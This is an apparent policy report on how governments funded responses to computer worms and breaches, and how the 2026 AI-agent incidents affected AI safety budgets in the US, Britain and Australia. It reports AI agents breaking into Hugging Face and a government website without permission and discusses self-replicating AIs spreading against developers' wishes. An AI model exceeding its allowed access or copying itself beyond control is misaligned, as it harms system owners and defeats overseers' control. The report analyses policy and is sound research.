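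| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Importance of data centers to their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | A new data center in their community | 76% opposed |
| CBS exit poll, November 2026 | Thousands of voters, on Election Day and in the weeks before | Whether AI does more harm than good | Most said more harm |
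| Academic survey, August 2026 | 1,000 adults, nationally representative | A data center in their community | 65% opposed |
| Poll figures cited by Wiblin | Americans | The pace of AI development | 67% too fast, 2% too slow |
| Poll figures cited by Wiblin | Americans | Keeping AI safety rules even if they slow development | About 80% in favor |

News reports differ on what NBC's first question was about. Nazzaro and Frazin describe it as a question about data centers, but The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same 56 percent total for "AI and data centers". If the question combined the two, voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of rogue AI would have given the same answer. The two exit polls also may not be independent, since the broadcasters have shared exit-poll data in past elections.

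The August survey asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centers. Environmental damage came first with 28 percent, followed by quality of life with 15 percent and broad distrust of AI and its industry with 13 percent. The last two are too close to rank, because a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The survey took place after the Hugging Face attack had become public, but because the question was about data centers, it may have missed people who feared AI but didn't mind the buildings.

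None of the poll questions were about an AI that copies itself. The polls suggest that voters would readily believe bad news about AI, and members of both parties opposed data centers. In the August survey, 52 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats opposed a local one. But voters can believe a problem is real without making it a priority. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters, data centers ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, The Free Press Journal reports. A self-copying AI would have to compete with the same concerns and, unlike a data center, would not be physically visible to voters.

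House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13, 2026, that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The next day, President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. This was two months after the Hugging Face attack, so even a widely reported incident had not changed his public position. If a replicator appeared, he could call it a hacking problem and pay for cybersecurity without admitting he had been wrong about AI.

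Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin guesses that getting those votes would take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Research money is easier to pass than a ban because Congress can put it into a large spending bill that a president would find hard to veto.

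### Whether repeated incidents build pressure

The incidents of 2026 seem to have added to one another's effect, at least among experts. Ji thought replication was worth considering because of the previous three months of revelations. Wiblin says the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. However, Downs described growing boredom as a normal part of the cycle, and the public may stop paying attention if it hears about an AI break-in every month.

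A small model with invented numbers can show when repeated incidents build public attention and when the public gets used to them. Suppose each incident adds one unit of attention, and the total halves every month. With an incident every month, attention just after each one goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2. With an incident every six months, it barely rises above 1, because attention to the last one has almost entirely faded. If incidents are monthly but each attracts only 70 percent as much new attention as the one before, the total rises from 1 to a peak of 1.2 after the second incident, then falls to 1.09, 0.89 and lower.

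A replicator would probably escape this decline at first, because it would be a new kind of event after a series of break-ins, but later replicators would no longer be new. Anthropic expects "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", including some that no human controls. People have become used to email spam in much the same way, and they buy filters without demanding a national research program. If the first replicators are slow and harmless, the public could get used to them before a dangerous one appears.

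Small incidents may still help legislators and their staff draft proposals, which would then be ready when a larger event created a chance to pass them. Wiblin recommends drafting them now, while there is still time to think carefully.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have paid more attention to whether replication will happen than to how governments would respond. *AI Warning Signs*, a market on Manifold, where people bet mainly with play money, copies a question from the forecasting site Metaculus. It resolves as yes if, before 2030, credible sources report that an AI system has replicated itself onto 50 or more devices. The replication must not rely on continued human control, and at least one copy must have copied itself in turn. At least 10 of the devices must belong to a different person or company. An accidental escape and a deliberate release both count.

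The market stood at 82 percent in April 2025, with only 18 traders and before any of the 2026 experiments. Palisade's chain of four machines would not have met the market's terms, and neither would the Toronto worm, which spread on the researchers' own network. The 200 television boxes would probably qualify, even though they did almost no damage. The 82 percent is therefore mostly a forecast of replication that does little damage, which is the kind least likely to change a budget.

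Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) is even less informative. In February 2025, its two forecasters had a median of November 2026. By July there were three, and the median had moved to May 2026. Both dates have passed, and whether the forecasters were right depends on the definition of replication.

The closest forecasting question on the political response is in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. In August 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 78 percent chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. An insufficient response could still include large research budgets, so this forecast is not evidence that governments would do nothing.

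In January 2025, 135 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave a 75 percent chance of an AI malfunction that caused at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, in 2021 dollars. A replicator would have to do far more than steal computing power to reach $1 billion, because even at $240,000 a day, the 5,000 copies on hijacked servers would need more than 11 years.

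## What earlier computer worms and breaches did to public budgets

Computer worms have spread across the internet since 1988, so governments have already had to decide what to pay for after an outbreak. None of those worms was an AI, but funding after an AI outbreak would be subject to much the same budget rules and competing claims. Four of the best-known are Morris (1988), Conficker (2008), WannaCry and NotPetya (both 2017). They differed widely in how much attention they drew, how soon investigators named a culprit and how much damage they did. The largest sum of money followed the SolarWinds breach of 2020, which was espionage rather than a worm.

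### The Morris worm

At about 5 p.m. on November 2, 1988, researchers at Cornell University spotted an unfamiliar program on their computers. By about 4 a.m. it had infected roughly 1,000 machines, according to the chronology in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). The network became so congested that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM.

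*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes four ways the worm spread. It sent itself through a debugging feature that programmers had left switched on in a mail program. It overflowed the memory of a program that looked up information about users. It guessed passwords, using people's names and a built-in list of 432 words such as "wizard". Once inside a local network, it moved between computers set up to accept each other's users without a password. The worm destroyed no files, but it kept copying itself until the machines became extremely slow. University programmers did most of the repair work, and by Friday evening they had removed the worm from most sites.

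The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is a guess. Somebody at MIT estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines there, and others applied that percentage to the 60,000 computers on the internet. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and he estimated the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The bottom of that range must be too low, because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory alone estimated its loss at $100,000.

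Three days after the worm's release, The New York Times identified its author as Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell. According to *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of the people who respond to such incidents, he had intended a harmless experiment. A jury convicted him in 1990.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a response team long before the verdict. Two DARPA scientists who had spent 72 hours coordinating the response by telephone sent the agency's head a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Claims Journal (2015) reports that on November 14, 12 days after the worm appeared, a senior DARPA official ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and the two agreed to set up the team at the institute. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on December 6,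 and the first emergency call came in that night.

DARPA already sponsored the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center, so setting up CERT there required no act of Congress, only what Slayton and Clarke call "a handshake agreement." By the end of the first week, CERT had four people working part-time. One early recruit was an administrative assistant who said she could do the job when she heard it involved answering phones and taking notes.

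GAO reported that CERT had five staff and more than 100 outside experts on call, and that it expected to depend on DARPA funding for three to five years. GAO gave no dollar figure, but five salaries and an office would probably have cost less than $1 million a year. A later National Science Foundation (1995) award provided $2,044,738 over three years, or about $680,000 a year, for CERT's work on preventing attacks.

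Very little of the first response was research. The Pentagon's review called for "intensified research and development" on viruses. GAO, which did most of its investigation between November 1988 and March 1989, found that three federal agencies were funding a good deal of computer security research, but none of it specifically on viruses. DARPA, a research agency, had paid a research institute for an emergency telephone line. Members of Congress introduced two bills on viruses, both about punishing the people who spread them and letting victims sue.

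The same center did eventually take on research. In 1996 its manager, Richard Pethia, told the Senate that CERT planned to put more emphasis on research and development, with guidance from DARPA. By 2009 its research program was large enough for an annual report, the Software Engineering Institute's *CERT Research Annual Report*. Communications of the ACM later reported that CERT had a staff of 250 and a budget of $70 million, mostly from the US government.

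The worm did not cause all of that growth. Incidents reported to CERT rose from 132 in 1989 to more than 2,400 in 1995, so other intruders also gave CERT good reason to expand. Some official interest also predated the worm, since the chairman of a House subcommittee had asked GAO for a review on October 14, 1988, 19 days before it appeared. But the speed of the agreement at Carnegie Mellon, and the memo that preceded it, make it hard to believe that DARPA would have set up CERT that autumn without the worm.

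### Conficker

Conficker was about a thousand times larger but had much less effect on public spending. It appeared on November 21, 2008, and used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, though many owners had not installed the patch. Each infected computer checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions from the worm's unknown author.

Researchers worked out how Conficker generated the addresses, so they could register them before its author did. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study of the response, describes an earlier attempt to use the same tactic against Srizbi, a network of computers that sent spam. The security company FireEye controlled Srizbi's addresses for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford to continue and the criminals took the network back. A small public grant might have let FireEye keep control for longer.

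The response to Conficker relied on volunteers. More than 30 companies, registrars, universities and government agencies joined the working group, according to Route Fifty (2011). Conficker's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 national and other domains. Buying them all would have cost $400,000 a day, assuming $8 each, so the volunteers needed the national registries to block them. In under three weeks, they persuaded most of the world's registries to help. The containment effort lasted nearly a year, according to ICANN (2010), the organization that coordinates internet names.

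The volunteers largely kept the author from using the network, but they could not clean the machines. A year after the first release, between 5 million and 13 million computers were still infected. The only known use of the network was to install spam software and a fake antivirus program that tricked people into paying.

Congress does not appear to have appropriated any money in response to Conficker, although it had an opportunity in the $787 billion economic stimulus that President Barack Obama signed on February 17, 2009, while the worm was spreading. Federal spending on computer security rose in those years, but largely under an initiative that President George W. Bush had started in January 2008, ten months before the worm appeared.

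The clearest public spending on Conficker was the Rendon Group's study, which the Department of Homeland Security's research directorate commissioned under an existing Air Force contract. The study recommended hiring two or three people to organize the volunteers in future, which would have cost about as much as CERT did when it started.

Conficker caused little trouble for the owners of infected computers, who had no reason to notice it because its author had designed it to use little computing power. Many of these computers were in India, Brazil and other countries where pirated copies of Windows were common. The danger was what the author might do next, and the volunteers' success made that danger look smaller.

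### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry worm began spreading on May 12, 2017, encrypting files and demanding payment to restore them. According to Europol, the European police agency, it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It stopped spreading when a British researcher registered a web address he had found in its code.

Britain's National Health Service was the best-known victim of WannaCry. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that the worm had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, and estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were canceled. The health department later estimated the total cost at £92 million.

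Two months after the WannaCry attack, the British government announced £21 million to protect major trauma centers. It added £25 million later in the same financial year and planned another £150 million over the following three years, for a total of £196 million, about twice the estimated damage. Officials reallocated the first £21 million from existing health budgets. The government had set aside £50 million for NHS data and computer security before the attack, so only part of the later spending counts as a response. The money paid mainly for firewalls, newer versions of Windows and central monitoring, and none was earmarked for research on worms.

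In the United States, WannaCry helped a bill that was already before Congress. The House of Representatives had passed an earlier version of the Modernizing Government Technology Act in 2016, and it passed the new version five days after the outbreak. The act created the Technology Modernization Fund to replace old federal computer systems. Congress attached it to a defense bill in December 2017 and authorized $250 million a year for two years. The fund received its first appropriation, $100 million, in March 2018 and had received $175 million in all by early 2021.

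NotPetya followed on June 27, 2017. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to a popular accounting program and then spread through corporate networks around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Donald Trump, estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

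The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. Sanctions and criminal charges followed, which cost taxpayers little. Congress passed no appropriation specifically for NotPetya. In September 2017, the State Department promised Ukraine about $5 million to strengthen its computer defenses. Some of that aid might have come without NotPetya, because hackers had already cut off power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

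The companies that NotPetya hit paid for their own recovery, and many then fought their insurers over the bill. If a self-copying AI system did most of its damage inside private companies, governments could again leave much of the cost to the machines' owners.

### SolarWinds and the 2021 rescue law

In 2020, intruders hid a backdoor in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The intruders then spied on roughly 100 companies and nine U.S. federal agencies, including the Treasury. FireEye discovered the breach while investigating a theft from its own network, and the news became public on December 13, after the intruders had been active for most of the year.

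The disclosure came at an unusually good time for anyone who wanted money for federal computer systems, because President-elect Joe Biden was preparing a very large pandemic relief bill. He published the plan on January 14, 2021, 32 days after the disclosure. Citing the recent breaches, he called the country's cybersecurity a crisis and requested $9 billion for the Technology Modernization Fund and $690 million for CISA, the agency that protects civilian federal networks.

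Biden signed the American Rescue Plan Act on March 11, 88 days after the disclosure. Section 4011 appropriated $1 billion for the fund, 11 percent of what Biden had requested, and section 4009 appropriated $650 million for CISA, 94 percent of the request. Together, the two sums were less than 0.1 percent of the $1.9 trillion law. Congress passed it through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and the Senate vote was 50 to 49. A separate bill for old government computers would have been much harder to pass.

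It's hard to say how much of the $1.65 billion was a response to SolarWinds. The fund already existed, and its supporters had been asking for more money for years. They gained another argument during the pandemic, when government websites struggled as millions of people applied for help. The $650 million for CISA is easier to connect to the breach, since its stated purpose in the law was "cybersecurity risk mitigation". Neither section set aside money for research.

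A little research money came later. The infrastructure law of November 2021 included $157.5 million for research at the Department of Homeland Security. Part of it was for testing industrial control systems and open-source software, but it also had to cover work on electromagnetic pulses and the protection of crowded places. SolarWinds was not the only recent shock by then, because criminals had also forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel pipeline.

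CISA's one-time money expired in September 2023, but its regular budget had grown from about $2.0 billion in fiscal 2021 to $2.9 billion in fiscal 2023. The Technology Modernization Fund, by contrast, received little new money after 2021, and Congress took back $100 million in 2024.

### What best explains the spending

The table shows the first identifiable public money after each event. It omits the later sums for CERT and the 2021 infrastructure law because too much else had happened by then to attribute them to the original events.

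| | Morris | Conficker | WannaCry | NotPetya | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1,000 to 6,000 computers slowed | Millions infected, little direct damage | About 19,000 NHS appointments canceled | More than $10 billion | Spying on nine US agencies |
| Time to public attribution | 3 days | Author unknown in 2010 | 7 months | Nearly 8 months | 23 days (provisional), 4 months (formal) |
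| Time to money | 12 days | Study finished after 19 months | 2 months | 3 months | 88 days |
| Amount | Not published; about five staff | Cost of one study | £21 million at first, £196 million planned | About $5 million | $1.65 billion |
| Legal vehicle | Existing DARPA sponsorship | Existing Air Force contract | Existing health budgets at first | Foreign aid | American Rescue Plan Act |
| Recipient | Software Engineering Institute | The Rendon Group | NHS | Ukraine | Technology Modernization Fund and CISA |
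| Part for research | None aimed at viruses | The study | None earmarked | None earmarked | None earmarked |

The amount of damage explains very little about the public spending that followed. NotPetya was by far the most expensive of the five incidents but led to one of the smallest payments. The Morris worm probably cost less than $10 million, yet it led to an organization that lasted for decades.

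Identifying the attacker does not explain much either. Britain announced its first money for hospitals five months before the United States blamed North Korea. Congress passed the 2021 law a month before the US government formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service as the SolarWinds intruder. In the Morris case everyone knew who was responsible, but CERT's work would have been the same if nobody had. To repair a network, officials need to know which flaw the intruder used, and they can often learn that without identifying the intruder.

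Money for defense may therefore not depend on the attribution step. The five cases are weaker evidence about money for alignment research, because investigators never had to establish that the culprit was an AI.

An available source of money explains the record better, but it helps only if someone with influence wants to use it. DARPA had a sponsored institute, the British health department had a capital budget, and Biden had a relief bill. If FireEye had discovered the SolarWinds breach in April 2021 instead of December 2020, Biden would have needed another bill. The stimulus of February 2009 came at an equally convenient time to fund a response to Conficker, but Congress used none of it for that.

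Whether an attack leads to more public spending may depend on who its victims are. The Morris worm struck a network that DARPA had built, along with several national laboratories. WannaCry hit a public health service, and the SolarWinds intruders were inside the Treasury. In each case the victims included the government or institutions it funded, which could request money through existing channels. Conficker infected some government computers, but most of its victims were households and companies. NotPetya's largest losses were also private. By this reasoning, an AI system that copied itself onto 50 federal servers would increase public budgets more than one that copied itself onto 50,000 television boxes.

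That explanation is plausible, but five cases can't prove it. Four yes-or-no factors (severe damage, quick attribution, an available source of money and a public victim) can combine in 16 ways, of which five cases can cover at most five. The comparison also mixes countries and decades. Pethia told Congress in 2003 that the Morris worm was the first computer security incident to make headline news (*Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*). No later worm could have that advantage, but the first AI replicator might.

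The five cases are more consistent on research: none of the initial funding included a research program on the kind of software or intrusion that had caused the incident. Even so, if the cases were a random sample, zero out of five would be compatible with a true rate as high as 45 percent. They are also a poor guide in one respect, because ordinary worms posed few deep scientific questions. Programmers at Berkeley had repairs for the Morris worm within two days. Nobody could issue a similar repair for an AI that had learned to spread against its developer's wishes, so the argument for research would be stronger.

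### Outbreaks that people have forgotten

All five cases are famous, some partly because governments reacted to them, so they make spending look like a more common response than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 200 serious outbreaks led to new public money. If people remember those 10 and another 10 for other reasons, half of the famous outbreaks led to new money, compared with 5 percent of all outbreaks.

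Slayton and Clarke's history covers some less famous events. In 1989, a worm called WANK spread through computers on another network, DECnet. Teams in different places analyzed it separately, and small errors kept them from realizing they were all studying the same worm. The main result was closer cooperation among existing response teams. In 1992, hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. The universities stopped them and asked the Australian government to pay for a permanent response team. The government refused, and the universities started one anyway on a very small budget.

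Choosing cases by worm or breach also leaves out money that had another cause. The Cyber Security Research and Development Act of 2002 was much closer to a research program than anything that followed the five events. It authorized about $900 million over five years for grants, fellowships and research centers, though Congress then appropriated well under that amount. Two large worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread in the summer and autumn of 2001, but the September 11 attacks did far more to get the act through Congress.

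## Whether the AI-agent incidents of 2026 moved budgets

The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence than any ordinary worm of how governments spend after an AI acts outside its developer's control. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of several organizations without permission, including Hugging Face and an Australian government website. None of the agents replicated in the wild, so the incidents test only the later steps of the chain, not the first. The developers admitted responsibility and newspapers covered the story for months, so a failure to attribute the break-ins can't explain any lack of new funding.

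Simply comparing budgets before and after the incidents would be misleading, because governments already planned to spend more on AI safety. Proposals from before July 21, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, give some idea of what governments would have spent anyway.

### What CAISI's supporters wanted before July

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. Congress settled CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding in January, as part of $55 million for AI research at NIST, according to MeriTalk. The explanatory statement, in which appropriators tell agencies how to divide the money in a spending law, set "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells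 lawmakers* reports that the center also received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

In April 2026, the White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for fiscal 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, breaks down the increase of about $16 million. Roughly $11 million would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million to researching the most advanced models and publishing the results. The money would also support 34 new positions.

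The same request would have cut NIST as a whole by more than half, from $1,847 million to $854 million. About $663 million of that cut would have come from dropping one-time projects that Congress had added in 2026. But the White House also wanted to cut $28 million from quantum research and $19 million from biotechnology. So it had singled out AI for an increase three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

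Some House members wanted far more. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Three weeks later, the House Science Committee took up H.R. 9363, a narrower bill that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) recounts that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin,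 also favored a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

The committee approved the bill 29 to 0. Members had also added work for CAISI through amendments, which are listed in the House Science Committee's record of the session. One covers standards for AI agents, another covers research into why AI models produce the answers they do, and a third would have CAISI track trends in AI systems that carry out AI research. On the same day, the committee approved a separate bill for a voluntary program to report flaws in AI systems. Legislators had therefore already agreed on many of the topics that the summer's incidents later made famous.

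| Date in 2026 | Step | Amount for CAISI | Did it provide money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fiscal 2026 spending agreement | Up to $10 million | Yes, once it became law |
| April | White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | No |
| June 4 | Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million a year for three years | No |
| June 25 | H.R. 9363, as approved in committee | $20 million a year for six years | No |
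| June 25 | Obernolte's amendment, withdrawn | $100 million a year for six years | No |
| September 2 | Continuing resolution to December 11 | About $10 million a year, unless it contains an exception | Yes |

The authorizations in the table would allow $300 million, $120 million and $600 million over their full terms, but CAISI could not spend any of that money without an appropriation.

### The week of the disclosure

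The day after OpenAI came forward, Obernolte questioned Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, at a House hearing on the 2027 budget. Obernolte said the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the center would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources and said the government has trouble recruiting people who can test advanced models because private companies pay them much more.

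Both men were repeating earlier positions. Obernolte had proposed the same $100 million twice in June, and Kratsios was defending a budget that already included an increase. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said at the June session that she would have supported the $100 million amendment. The attack gave Obernolte a much better argument for the $100 million, but there is no sign that it changed the amount he proposed.

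The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents, also may not have been a response to OpenAI's disclosure. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, two days after the disclosure, but they had taken it from the June 4 draft, which already contained a reporting requirement.

The disclosure also came as the House was putting off its spending decisions. That week it passed a stopgap that would have kept the government open until December 4, according to CBS News' *House passes short-term bill to punt government funding fight past midterm elections*. Members wanted to avoid a funding fight before the November elections. Anyone seeking an extra $73 million for CAISI would have had to persuade them to reopen a bill meant to change as little as possible.

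Interest in AI legislation did grow. In mid-September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. But Obernolte and Trahan had split their draft into 11 bills, and none had reached the House floor by then (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December.

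### The unfinished budget for 2027

The House Appropriations Committee reported its bill for NIST, *H.R. 8845* (2026), on May 15, two months before the attack, so the bill could not have been a response to it. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the bill would give NIST's research account $725 million, excluding projects requested by individual members, a cut of $119 million. The $725 million is also about $4 million less than the White House wanted. Any increase for CAISI would have to come out of this smaller account.

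The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had much more time and released its own bill on November 12, almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. It includes AI among several fields the money should support but gives no separate amount for CAISI. NIST received about $1.18 billion in 2026, excluding the one-time projects. Under the Senate's total, too, more money for CAISI would mean less for another part of NIST.

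The explanatory statement for another Senate spending bill contains a clearer reaction to AI, but it is a request for information. The committee worried that AI models could attack financial institutions through zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about. It told the Treasury Department to brief legislators on the danger within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The bill would keep the Treasury's cybersecurity account at its 2026 level of $59 million, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. It would also keep funding for the Technology Modernization Fund, which received $1 billion after SolarWinds, at $5 million.

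Neither chamber's figures will be binding until both agree on a law. Congress postponed that decision on September 1 with a continuing resolution, which President Trump signed the next day. Kalra (2026), in *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms*, expected the outcome to depend on the election. According to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, by November 30 the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills, the Senate had passed none, and none had become law.

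In early December, another stopgap looked likely. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, said he heard nobody talking about finishing the regular bills and expected an extension to February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). The White House suggested March 31, while Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, preferred February. On December 3, Polymarket bettors put the chance of a shutdown by December 12 at 17.5 percent, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

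A continuing resolution can include exceptions, known as anomalies, for programs that cannot wait. In late November, the White House sent Congress a list of those it wanted. The items in news reports included $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program, more than $21 billion for submarines, and provisions for wildfire suppression, NASA's Moon program and a rule on hemp products (CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes a Republican senator's irritation at the hemp provision). None of the reported items was for CAISI. Raising its funding from $10 million to the requested $27 million would have added $17 million, less than a thousandth of the sum for submarines.

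At the stopgap rate of $10 million a year, CAISI can spend about $2 million between October 1 and December 11, and about $5 million by the end of March. If Congress then gave it $27 million for the full year, it would have six months to spend the remaining $22 million and fill its new positions. If Congress instead extended the stopgap through September, CAISI would stay at $10 million, even though the White House and the House Science Committee had wanted more before any of the incidents became public.

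NIST also could not easily make up the difference from its own funds. MeriTalk reports that the 2026 spending agreement required agencies to get approval from Congress before shifting money to create new programs or cutting an existing program's staff or funding by more than 5 percent. A small study of AI agents would probably fit within those limits, but a tenfold expansion of CAISI would not.

The government reacted very differently when technical problems in air traffic control forced a nationwide halt to takeoffs in mid-November. Within about a week, the transportation secretary had sent Congress an emergency request for $50.1 billion to rebuild the control system, according to *The Topline* (2026), an appropriations newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. A program of that size takes more than a week to design, so officials must have had much of the plan ready.

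Obernolte had a plan ready for CAISI too, but the grounded flights had disrupted travel across the country, and a cabinet member was willing to request the money as an emergency. The request was still far from certain to succeed, because members of both parties were skeptical and several senior ones wanted to know the root cause of the failure before approving anything.

### Britain's October package

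The British government announced new money for AI security on October 24, four days before its Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, a report from the news agency AFP, gives two amounts, an additional £120 million for UK AISI and £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory. The package also included AI tools for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so the total is at least £220 million.

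The extra £120 million for UK AISI is almost twice its existing annual budget. The Straits Times put that budget at about 120 million Australian dollars, or roughly £63 million at the exchange rates implied by the newspaper's conversions. Spread over three years, the extra money would raise the annual budget by more than 60 percent.

Ministers said the economy would benefit from AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, spoke of staying ahead of new threats and building more critical technology in Britain. AFP made the link to the year's incidents, reporting that worries about AI had grown after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during tests. That explanation is reasonable, but a journalist's account of the background is weaker evidence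 than a minister's statement of the cause would be.

An even more recent event could also explain the announcement. On October 22, two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. A finance ministry probably couldn't agree on an extra £120 million in two days, but the government could have changed how it presented the package. The PHP flaws may have influenced its decision to announce the package before the Budget, or its emphasis on infrastructure, more than they influenced the amount.

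Anthropic's warning about self-replicating models came out on October 12, which also left little time for it to influence the decision. AFP does not list replication among the reasons for the funding. The biosecurity laboratory is meant to detect and track biological threats, so it has little to do with either the warning or the break-ins. Its inclusion suggests that ministers were funding a broader program on AI risks, part of which they may have wanted before the summer.

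The incidents probably helped UK AISI get more money, because its increase came in the first Budget after them and they involved the kind of model it tests. They could account for anything from a small part of the £120 million to nearly all of it. If the Treasury had already planned to give the institute £80 million, for example, the incidents would account for at most £40 million. Only records of the Treasury's plans from before July could show how much the incidents added.

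### Australia's new regulator

Australia's government had the most direct reason to spend, since an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites. It also had a small institute to build on, the Australian AI Safety Institute, which received about A$30 million over four years, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. That averages A$7.5 million a year, about one-sixteenth of the figure the newspaper gives for the institute's British counterpart.

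Experts quickly called for more testing. Alastair MacGibbon, a former cybersecurity adviser to the prime minister, called the breach a "wake-up call" and wanted a large funding increase for the institute so that it could test safeguards with AI laboratories. Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University wanted the government to attack its own systems regularly with AI agents, because year-old test results would be little help in judging the risk from newer agents. Both proposals would need money every year.

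The breach changed the Australian government's plans. The government had created an Office of AI in July to oversee national standards, but Hussain said the standards it was coordinating concerned data centers and copyright. None dealt with a foreign company's agent getting into a government system. After the breach became public in September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up a task force, and on November 10 his government accepted all of the resulting recommendations.

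The main result is the planned regulator. According to the Czech news site ČT24, which carried a Reuters report, it will inspect the precautions companies take when they develop and use AI systems, assess serious risks and evaluate models itself. It will also be able to impose heavy fines.

The reported measures came with no sum of money for either the regulator or the institute, though the regulator will certainly cost something. If it hired 60 specialists at A$250,000 a year each, including overhead (both numbers are invented), they would cost A$15 million a year, twice the institute's average annual funding. Whether any of this would count as research depends on whether the evaluations include developing better tests for dangerous behavior or only check that companies have followed their own safety plans, which is inspection.

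Australia normally publishes a mid-year budget update in December and a full budget in May. These are the first obvious occasions to fund the November promises, so it is too early to conclude that the breach brought no money. But in the 47 days between Albanese's announcement of the break-in and his acceptance of the recommendations, the government decided on rules and had not yet decided on a budget.

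### Incidents, elections and calendars

The three governments had reached very different points by early December:

| | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's earlier funding | $10 million a year | About £63 million a year | About A$7.5 million a year |
| Increase proposed before the incidents became public | $17 million in the White House request; $100 million a year in draft legislation | Unknown | Unknown |
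| New money for the institute after the incidents | None beyond the stopgap | £120 million pledged | No sum announced |
| Main legislative response | Bills waiting for a vote | Budget measures | A reporting law and regulator planned for 2027 |
| Next chance for money | Stopgap or full-year spending law | Parliament's approval of departmental spending | Mid-year update or May budget |

Britain was the first to commit money, even though Australia had a government victim. Britain had a Budget 14 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while Australia was between budgets and the US Congress had agreed to postpone its decisions until after an election. This fits what happened after earlier worms and breaches, when funding depended more on whether a source of money was available than on the amount of damage.

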